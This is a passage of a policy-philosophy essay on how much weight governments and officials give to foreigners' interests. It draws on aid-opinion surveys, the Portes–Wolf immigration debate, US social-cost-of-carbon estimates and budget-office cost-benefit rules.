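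Leaders' discretion is still limited if we reject the members-only view. In *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, Buchanan accepts that a state's primary duty is to its own citizens, and concludes that fighting a war for foreigners is so serious that states need special institutional procedures to authorise it. So there may be a duty to intervene that no leader is entitled to carry out on her own judgment. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón gives a different reason for allowing such wars in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*. He argues that a major purpose of governments is to protect rights that people have simply as persons, so a government that seriously violates those rights loses its claim to be left alone. This explains why a tyrant can't complain when foreign troops arrive, but not why those troops should risk their lives or their country's taxpayers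 should fund the war.

### How much freedom different officials have

Elected politicians have the most freedom. They can campaign on a promise to help foreigners, or act first and defend the decision at the next election, as they do on many domestic matters. They can also resign. The Independent reported in 2025 that Anneliese Dodds had left her post as Britain's international development minister over the government's decision to cut aid and spend the money on defence. But a politician shouldn't hide what she is doing, because voters can't hold her to account for a policy they don't know about.

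A civil servant with discretion has less freedom, because ministers gave her that discretion for a purpose. Suppose she is choosing between two safety tests for imported vegetables that protect British shoppers equally well, but one would ruin many small farmers in Kenya. Benvenisti's tie-breaker would require her to choose the other, and she may do so without consulting anyone. If the test that spares the farmers would noticeably raise food prices in Britain, she should explain the choice to her minister and let him make it.

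An official should also be willing to tell a minister the real reason for her advice. Suppose a Treasury official favours immigration for the sake of global welfare, as some people suspected of Gus O'Donnell, but tells ministers only that it will raise GDP. Even if that is true, he has kept from them something they would want to know when deciding how far to trust his advice.

Other officials apply a law that already tells them to help foreigners. Under Britain's International Development Act 2002, a minister may give development assistance if satisfied that it is likely to reduce poverty. Parliament has set that aim, so an official who uses aid money to help people in Malawi isn't substituting her own morality for the voters' wishes. If polls show that voters have turned against aid, she should carry on until Parliament or her ministers change the policy.

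Such a statute can also stop ministers from putting their own country first. In 1991 the British government approved aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, although the senior civil servant in the aid department had formally objected that it was a bad use of the money. Ministers were worried about Britain's credibility and its trade with Malaysia. In 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful, because the law allowed spending only to promote development and the project was economically unsound. The civil servant who objected was defending both taxpayers and the people the aid was supposed to help.

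Aid officials need rules like this because the usual checks on them are weak. Tesón (2024), in *Foreign Aid and Freedom*, points out that the taxpayers who fund aid and the people who receive it belong to different political constituencies. If a new well is dry, the villagers who can see this can't vote against the minister who paid for it, and the taxpayers who can vote will probably never see the well. So voters' consent to an aid budget doesn't ensure that officials spend it properly.

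Voters may not always be the only people whose consent matters. Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that whether a democracy may close its borders on its own authority depends on who is owed a justification. If it must justify border control to the people it keeps out, a vote of citizens alone doesn't settle the matter. This applies less to aid, because a government that sends food abroad takes money only from its own taxpayers. Their agreement therefore matters in a way that it doesn't when the government uses force on foreigners.

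### What people say they want

The best international evidence comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), which used the 2020 Gallup World Poll to question 63,788 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a similar amount in local terms, and had to divide all of it between two strangers with the same standard of living, one from their own country and one from anywhere in the world. On average across countries, they gave 37.5% to the person from anywhere in the world.

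In the simplest version of the researchers' model, each person's share is proportional to the weight the giver puts on them. Someone who gives 37.5% to the foreigner and 62.5% to the compatriot therefore acts as if *w* were 37.5 ÷ 62.5, or 0.6. This average doesn't describe a typical person, though. Across all the survey's choices, including those between a relative or neighbour and a stranger, half the answers were equal splits and 15% gave everything to the closer person. Cappelen and colleagues also reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents, who seemed to have mixed up the two recipients, which lowers the average somewhat.

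The interviewers asked half the sample what would be morally right instead of what people would do. Their answers hardly differed from the other half's, which suggests that most people who favour a compatriot see nothing wrong in it.

In the same survey, people rated how far they agreed that the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than elsewhere, from 1 (strong agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). Average answers ranged from about 1.3 among those who most favoured people close to them to about 1.7 among the most even-handed. So even people who divide their own imaginary money almost equally tend to want their government to focus on the poor at home. We would expect this if they distinguish between how much foreigners matter and what a government is for. But someone could want that focus and still want a large aid budget.

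Support for governments helping foreigners is higher in surveys that describe a particular policy. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, make firms buy permits, and use the money to pay every adult on earth the same basic income. They told respondents what the plan would cost the average person in their country. 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported it.

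Fabre and colleagues also asked people which group they defend when they vote. A third chose their fellow citizens (or Europeans), while 42% chose either all humans or all sentient beings. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre 2025) reports a later survey of 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, in which 45% gave one of the two broader answers and 32% chose fellow citizens. Many voters apparently don't vote only to look after their own country, which is a problem for the argument that an official must ignore foreigners because her voters would want her to.

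### What happens when surveys name the cost

Naming the cost of aid can raise or lower support, depending on what people compare it with. Most Americans greatly overestimate what their government spends on aid. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, the average guess was 26% of the federal budget, but the true figure was about 1%. After respondents heard the true figure, the share who thought the country spent too much fell from 58% to 34%. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Foreign Aid* reports that 89% of 1,160 adults surveyed in February 2025 wanted to spend at least 1% of the budget on aid. According to Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, these respondents had learned that this cost the median taxpayer about $60 a year.

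The Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 2,022 likely voters in June 2026. At the start, 54% had a favourable view of aid. When they heard that aid had made up 1% of the budget before the cuts of 2025, 78% called that about right or too low. The foundation supports aid and the sample was not random, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

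People are much less generous when they have to choose between aid and something else. YouGov's *Britons support cutting overseas aid to increase defence spending* found in 2025 that 65% backed the cut that led Dodds to resign, and only 20% opposed it. Yet in polling by More in Common, 65% of Britons also thought it important for their country to help eradicate global poverty. A minister could cite either figure as proof that the public supported her. When More in Common asked about aid itself, 39% were in favour and 35% against, and three-quarters of people had no strong view.

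How a survey describes the amount may also matter. A sum in billions may sound large even next to the size of an economy, whereas $60 a year doesn't. The Development Engagement Lab, a research group, tells people their government's total aid spending and the size of the economy, then asks whether the aid budget should rise or fall. Oh (2026) reports in *What is aid for* that support for keeping or raising the budget has settled at around 50% in France, Germany and the United States and 45% in Britain. In France and Germany, it was about 70% in 2020.

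Support can also fall when people see arguments about a policy. When Fabre and colleagues showed some Americans six arguments against their climate plan and three in favour, support was 11 percentage points lower than among people who hadn't seen the list. In Europe, support was 7 points lower when they asked people to sign a petition to their head of state's office, though 69% were still willing. While 62% of respondents wanted more foreign aid, only 17% wanted it unconditionally. The others wanted assurances, most often that the money would reach people in need, and nearly half of them wanted other rich countries to give more too.

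Even sincere support may have little influence on politicians. Fabre found that people rarely mentioned global inequality when he asked them to describe their concerns in their own words. They also underestimated their compatriots' support for the climate plan, typically by 16 points. Pendlington (2026), in *Remaking the Case for International Development*, notes that governments have cut aid with little or no public resistance, despite polls showing high support for it. An official might reasonably conclude that voters would allow more help than foreigners now get, but that few would mind much if it stopped.

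### What a majority could settle

Politicians sometimes describe public opinion as consent. In 2025 the British minister Douglas Alexander said of aid that "public consent has been withdrawn". *What does the UK public really think about aid* (2025) replies that if consent was withdrawn, it was withdrawn long ago. Support for aid spending was 43% in 2013, when Britain first reached the 0.7% target, and 45% in June 2025. If a government needed a majority in the polls to act, much of Britain's aid in those years would have lacked authority, and so would many domestic policies.

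A poll is a poor substitute for a vote. The people who answer it have usually had no chance to hear both sides, and they don't bear the consequences of their answers. Officials get their authority from elections and statutes, while polls mainly help politicians guess how an election might go. A civil servant may tell her minister that 70% of the public favour a tax to help poor countries, but she may not collect the tax on the basis of that poll.

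If a majority has properly approved help for foreigners, the objection that officials are acting without the voters' consent no longer applies. Some taxpayers will still disagree, but some also disagree with paying for opera or submarines, and nobody thinks each objector has a veto. Majority approval doesn't make the help a duty or show that the amount is right, and it couldn't make harming foreigners acceptable.

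If voters refuse to help foreigners, whether an official may help anyway depends on whether the voters were free to refuse. If helping is optional, she may not override their refusal, just as she could not if the cricket club decided against the malaria nets. If they have a duty to help, they are wrong to refuse, but it is still doubtful that an official may take their money without legal authority and do it for them. She can argue with them, publish the facts, or leave the job and campaign. An immediate emergency is an exception, so Endicott's warship captain needn't ask the taxpayers before she saves the fishing crew.

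## How much weight official calculations give to foreigners

In the Richland example from *Immigration*, five citizens earn 10 each and people in Poorland earn 1 each. Policy A admits one immigrant and raises everyone's income in Richland to 15, B admits five and raises it to 12, and C admits 20 and lowers it to 9. When immigrants' gains are multiplied by a weight *w*, A has the largest total gain if *w* is below about 0.21 and C has the largest if it is higher. B never has the largest total.

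These figures treat income as welfare and assume that nobody left behind in Poorland gains or loses. If doubling someone's income instead does the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor, as economists often assume, the immigrants' gains are much larger than the citizens' losses, and C is best once *w* is above about 0.06. But if each departure makes the people left behind worse off by 3, perhaps because the emigrants are doctors, then on the original figures C is best only when *w* is above about 0.34. So two officials who give foreigners the same weight could still recommend different policies.

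### What GDP counts

A finance ministry is more likely to look at GDP than at a weighted sum. Richland's total income is 50 if it admits nobody, 90 under A, 120 under B and 225 under C. A ministry that wants the highest GDP will choose C, as will an official who counts everyone equally. GDP favours immigration even more than equal weighting does, because it includes an immigrant's whole income, not just the increase over what he earned at home. A ministry that wants the highest GDP per head will choose A.

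This makes Gus O'Donnell's advice harder to interpret. If the Treasury measured British welfare by GDP, as Jonathan Portes said, an official trying to maximise British welfare could have argued for as open an immigration policy as possible, and so could one trying to maximise global welfare.

Martin Wolf thought the Treasury's use of total GDP was scandalous. In his exchange with Portes, which NIESR published, he called it "a ludicrous measure of the benefits of immigration", because a government that wanted to maximise it would abolish immigration controls. He wanted to know how immigration affected the incomes of people already in Britain, and how it divided the gains and losses among them.

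Portes preferred GDP per head to total GDP, and thought that a policy that raised it would nearly always help existing residents too. Highly productive immigrants pay more in tax than they receive in benefits and services, and they probably reduce wage inequality by competing with other well-paid people. This is plausible, but a government that targeted GDP per head would also turn away some people who would make its citizens richer. Suppose Richland has five citizens who earn 10 each. Five immigrants arrive and earn 5 each, and their work raises each citizen's income to 11. Every citizen gains, but average income falls from 10 to 8.

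### Portes and Wolf on future immigrants

Portes and Wolf agreed that skilled immigration was good for Britain, so the weight they gave to the immigrants hardly affected their conclusions about it. They disagreed more about less skilled immigrants. Portes said studies had found almost no harm to British workers. Wolf accepted this but thought the effects were small because immigration had been small relative to the labour market.

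Portes compared migration to trade, arguing that a British call-centre worker faces much the same competition whether an Indian company wins the contract or Indians come to Britain to do the job. Wolf replied that immigrants can also compete for the many jobs that trade doesn't affect, such as cutting hair. He feared that free movement would pull unskilled wages in rich countries down towards the world level while landowners and investors gained, but he accepted that the world would produce more. An official who agreed with Wolf's economics would therefore need to decide how much the immigrants' gains mattered.

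Portes asked when an immigrant's weight should rise from 0 to 1. Wolf compared this to the change some people see between a foetus and a baby, and then to joining a club. But a would-be immigrant is already a person whose life can go well or badly, so the comparison with a foetus assumes much of what Wolf needs to show. The club is a better comparison, but it explains only why members may come first, not why outsiders should count for nothing.

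Portes's question also has practical consequences. Suppose Richland adopts policy C but charges each of its 20 immigrants 2 a year and divides the 40 among its five citizens. Each citizen ends up with 17, more than under A, and each immigrant with 7, seven times what he had at home. If people still come on these terms, even a government that gives immigrants no weight will prefer the policy that does the most good for the world.

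But once the immigrants are settled members, the government is supposed to count them equally. It then has no good reason to keep taking money from 20 people who earn 9 and giving it to five others who also earn 9. If the citizens foresee this, they may refuse to admit the immigrants, and everyone will be worse off than under policy C with the fee. Wolf's own proposal partly avoids the problem. He would auction work permits for fixed periods and let people who had worked in Britain long enough apply for citizenship, so immigrants would pay for admission but would not remain second-class members for life.

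### The price of a ton of carbon

American officials have had to choose a weight more openly when regulating greenhouse gases. The social cost of carbon is the net harm, in money, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) explains how to estimate it. Analysts project population, income and emissions, then the effect on the climate and the resulting damage, such as deaths from heat, lost crops and flooded buildings. They repeat the projections with a small extra pulse of emissions. The social cost is the extra damage per ton, converted into today's money.

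If the social cost is $190 a ton, a rule that prevents a million tons of emissions has a climate benefit of $190 million. Officials can compare this with the rule's cost. The benefit they calculate is much smaller if they leave out damage abroad.

They also get a smaller benefit if they discount the future more steeply. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 3% it counts as about $5, and at 7% as about 12 cents. Greenstone (2023), in *US Climate Policy in a Global Context*, lists the values that successive administrations used:

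| Date | Whose damage counted | Value per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Everyone's | $52 |
| 2017 | Damage in the United States | $1–$8 |
| February 2021 | Everyone's | $52 |
| September 2022 (draft) | Everyone's | $190 |

The drop in 2017 came only partly from giving less weight to foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the $8 figure used a 3% discount rate and the $1 figure used a 7% rate. So the higher rate alone cut the figure to an eighth, and it reduced the weight given to future Americans as well as future foreigners.

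EPA's final report put the global cost at $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030, at a near-term rate of 2%. This isn't quite a *w* of 1, because the calculation adds up what people would be willing to pay to avoid the damage, and poor people can't pay much. Shimberg explains in an undergraduate thesis that EPA's method puts a higher value on preventing a death in a rich country than in a poor one. When she gave every death the same value, her central estimate was $380 a ton, twice the figure EPA had proposed. Her range ran from $10 to $998, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but the way deaths are valued clearly affects the result.

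### How much of the damage is American

The domestic figure of $1 to $8 was almost certainly too low even for an official who cared only about Americans. It covered physical damage inside the country's borders, as far as the models of the time could measure it, but not harm that reaches Americans through other countries. For example, floods in Thailand in 2011 cost the American company Western Digital $199 million and raised the price of electronics for American consumers. EPA also points to the nine million Americans who live abroad, American investments, and more than 500 overseas military sites.

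Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues published better domestic estimates in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) and revised them in October 2026. Most of the researchers are economists at EPA, though they write in their own names. They reran several studies of how temperature affects American GDP, using the same assumptions about population, growth and the climate for each. The damage to Americans from a ton emitted in 2030 was between $10 and $65. Adding deaths from heat and wildfire smoke, which GDP largely misses, raised the range to between $46 and $99. The estimates still leave out many kinds of harm, including much of what might reach Americans from abroad.

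These figures suggest that many cheap emissions cuts are worth making for Americans' sake, and that the weight on foreigners matters mainly for expensive ones. If avoiding a ton of emissions costs $40, even an official with a *w* of 0 should favour it, because Americans alone gain at least $46. If it costs $150, the gain to Americans is not enough to justify it. Taking EPA's $230 as the total damage, an official should then favour the cut only if her *w* is above a figure somewhere between 0.39 and 0.57. These calculations are only a rough guide, because they combine estimates from different models and treat a dollar of damage as equally bad for everyone.

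### The budget office's rules

The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House, tells agencies how to weigh costs against benefits. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told them to focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report any international effects separately. The answer to Portes's question is therefore that a Burundian's weight in the main analysis rises from 0 to 1 when she moves to Ohio, even if she never becomes a citizen.

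Agencies have never excluded foreigners completely. EPA notes that agencies customarily count the full cost of a regulation to businesses operating in the United States, even when foreign owners or customers bear some of it. So under a domestic-only carbon value, a German shareholder's losses from an American pollution rule counted in full, but a German farmer's crop losses from American pollution did not count at all. I can't think of a theory of what officials owe foreigners that would justify this combination.

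The 2003 circular also allowed the emphasis to vary by regulation, and federal officials relied on this when they used global carbon values from 2009 to 2016. The budget office's 2023 revision still said that the main analysis should often focus on citizens and residents, but it listed reasons to include foreigners living abroad. Effects on them might serve as a proxy for effects on Americans or on national interests that were hard to measure. Counting them might encourage other countries to cooperate, or the law might support it. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, agencies that used a global analysis also had to report the effects on Americans separately if they could do so with reasonable accuracy.

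None of the listed reasons is that foreigners matter in themselves, so George Kennan could have accepted the revision without changing his view of what a government is for. An American official could therefore include the whole world's climate damage in her calculation while giving foreigners no weight in her moral reasoning.

### Counting foreign damage to help Americans

The most interesting of these reasons is reciprocity. The United States produces about 12% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so most of the climate damage Americans suffer comes from emissions elsewhere. If every government counted only the damage to its own people, each would cut emissions too little, for the same reason that none of the ten states in the earlier example paid for research. EPA argues that Americans do better if their government counts global damage and other governments respond by doing the same.

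An official who uses the global value will pay up to $230 to avoid a ton of emissions that would have done Americans between $46 and $99 of damage. For avoiding a ton at $230 to be worth the cost to Americans alone, it must lead other countries to cut their own emissions by between about 1.3 and 4 tons. Cheaper cuts need smaller reductions from other countries.

EPA cites Houser and colleagues, who compared the cuts that countries pledged under the 2015 Paris Agreement. For each ton that the United States pledged to cut, the rest of the world pledged to cut between 2.4 and 10.8 tons. These ratios would be more than enough in most cases if American action had caused the other pledges, but many governments had their own reasons to cut emissions, such as cleaner air or cheaper energy, and would have made some of these cuts anyway. The highest ratio also applies to the middle of the century,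 when the American share of emissions will be smaller.

Other evidence in EPA's report comes closer to showing cause and effect. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that when one country adopts a carbon price, others become more likely to do so. Larsen and colleagues estimated that American tax incentives for three new technologies would make them cheaper, eventually cutting emissions abroad by 2.4 to 2.9 tons for every ton cut at home. This estimate doesn't depend on other governments reciprocating, but it is a projection about subsidies, and a high carbon value in a regulation might not reduce the cost of any technology.

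Reciprocity can justify counting some foreign damage even if it is incomplete. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics doubt other countries would reciprocate completely, and the critics are probably right. The economist Matthew Kotchen calculated the carbon value each country would most want all countries to use, given its own costs and benefits. For the United States, this was nearly 75% of the global value in his model. Some small island states would prefer a value above the full global damage because they would gain so much from other countries' emissions cuts.

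Critics could also say that a government gets more by bargaining than by setting an example. If the United States will count damage to Indians whatever India does, India has less reason to offer anything in return. This is a good argument for making some expensive cuts conditional on a treaty, but a weaker one against using a global value in ordinary regulations, because other governments do seem to respond to American methods. Canada adopted EPA's new estimates in April 2023, while they were still in draft. Mexico announced in 2016 that it would align its methods with the American ones, but the technical talks did not take place while the United States was using domestic values.

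Reciprocity is also an unreliable reason to care about the people climate change will hurt most. Burundi emits so little that it has almost nothing to offer in return. Burundians benefit when large emitters cooperate with each other, but if that cooperation broke down, an official who counted damage in Burundi only because of reciprocity could stop counting it.

### A value of zero for Americans too

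In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of officials that had produced the federal estimates and withdrew its work. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that another of his orders revoked the 2023 circular and brought back the 2003 one. That might have meant a return to a low domestic value, as in 2017.

The administration went further in May 2025, when Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. It directed agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly required, and to look only at domestic effects unless the law demanded more. Even when agencies had to estimate emissions, they were not to put a monetary value on the harm, on the grounds that the uncertainties were too great.

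EPA applied this approach in February 2026, when it repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and its endangerment finding, the formal determination that these gases endanger public health and welfare. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency's analysis included no cost from the extra emissions. EPA argued that the repeal would change the global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

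The standards for power plants followed in September. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) write in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that EPA also proposed to find that it has no authority over power plants' climate pollution. They work for NRDC, a campaign group suing the agency over the repeal. Zycher (2026) writes in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* that the administration announced in late October that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production.

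These decisions leave out climate damage to Americans, such as damage in Florida, as well as damage to foreigners, so they are not an extreme form of putting citizens first. An official who served only Americans would want to include the $46 to $99 a ton, or at least her best guess at it. The analysis of the vehicle standards also left out local air pollution, which mostly harms people nearby. Resources for the Future estimated in November 2026 that the repeals, together with a further weakening of vehicle standards that EPA has proposed, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, mostly in the Midwest and East.

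So the policy has to rest on EPA's claims about uncertainty and about its legal powers. The courts will decide what the law allows, and their answer won't depend on how much foreigners matter. The argument from uncertainty is weak. If we don't know whether a ton does $50 or $300 of damage, zero is a worse estimate than either. A federal appeals court told officials in 2008 that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". Almost every rule changes the temperature very little, so if that were a reason to ignore a rule's effect on the climate, a government could ignore climate change however much harm all its decisions did together.

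Emissions also harm people, whereas cutting an aid budget withdraws help from them. Most philosophers who defend partiality allow much less of it when a government causes harm, and the International Court of Justice said in its 2025 opinion that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A carbon value that counts only domestic damage is therefore harder to defend than a small aid budget, even though both give foreigners little or no weight.

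### What tariffs and aid budgets reveal

In *How Many Foreigners Is an American Worth?*, published in First Things, the political scientist James Rogers asks how steep a trade-off between American and foreign lives is acceptable. He agrees with a Christian leader who would not put Americans out of work so that Brazilian families could have a second television. But he thinks the choice may instead be whether to let one American worker's wages stagnate so that five Indian families can live on five dollars a day instead of one dollar.

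Suppose again that doubling an income does the same good for anyone, and that a tariff would give the American a 10% raise while keeping the five Indian families poor. An official should then reject the tariff if *w* is above about 0.012. If free trade would cost the American half his income, she should reject the tariff only if *w* is above about 0.09. Both weights are low, so someone can put Americans well ahead of foreigners and still oppose the tariff. With the second television, the foreigners gain so little that the required weight might be close to 1 or higher. Rogers also suggests using some of the gains from trade to help the workers who lose, which would make the choice less painful, much as the entry fee does in Richland.

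Wolf's attempt to infer a weight near zero from the British budget was less successful, because *w* depends on how much good the next pound would do, and the size of a budget doesn't show that. A government that gave foreigners a high weight would still spend little on them if it could find few projects that worked.

A better test is to look at something the government refuses to fund. Suppose £1 million would prevent one death in Britain or 100 deaths abroad, and the government spends it in Britain. If its only aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible, counting each death abroad as *w* of a death in Britain, then its *w* must be below 0.01.

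Even this test can mislead, because governments are inconsistent about their own citizens too. Suppose a government will spend £2 million to prevent a death on the railways but only £200,000 to prevent one in a hospital. This would not show that it thinks a passenger matters ten times as much as a patient. Railway accidents may get more attention, or different departments may have set the two limits. So a tenfold gap between spending at home and abroad would be poor evidence of a low *w*. A hundredfold gap is harder to explain this way, though taxpayers' claims on their own money might explain part of it.

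Different policies can also imply very different weights. In 2023 the American government counted a dollar of climate damage in Burundi the same as a dollar of damage in Ohio, while spending about 1% of its budget on foreign aid. Different people made these decisions for different reasons, so no single value of *w* explains both.
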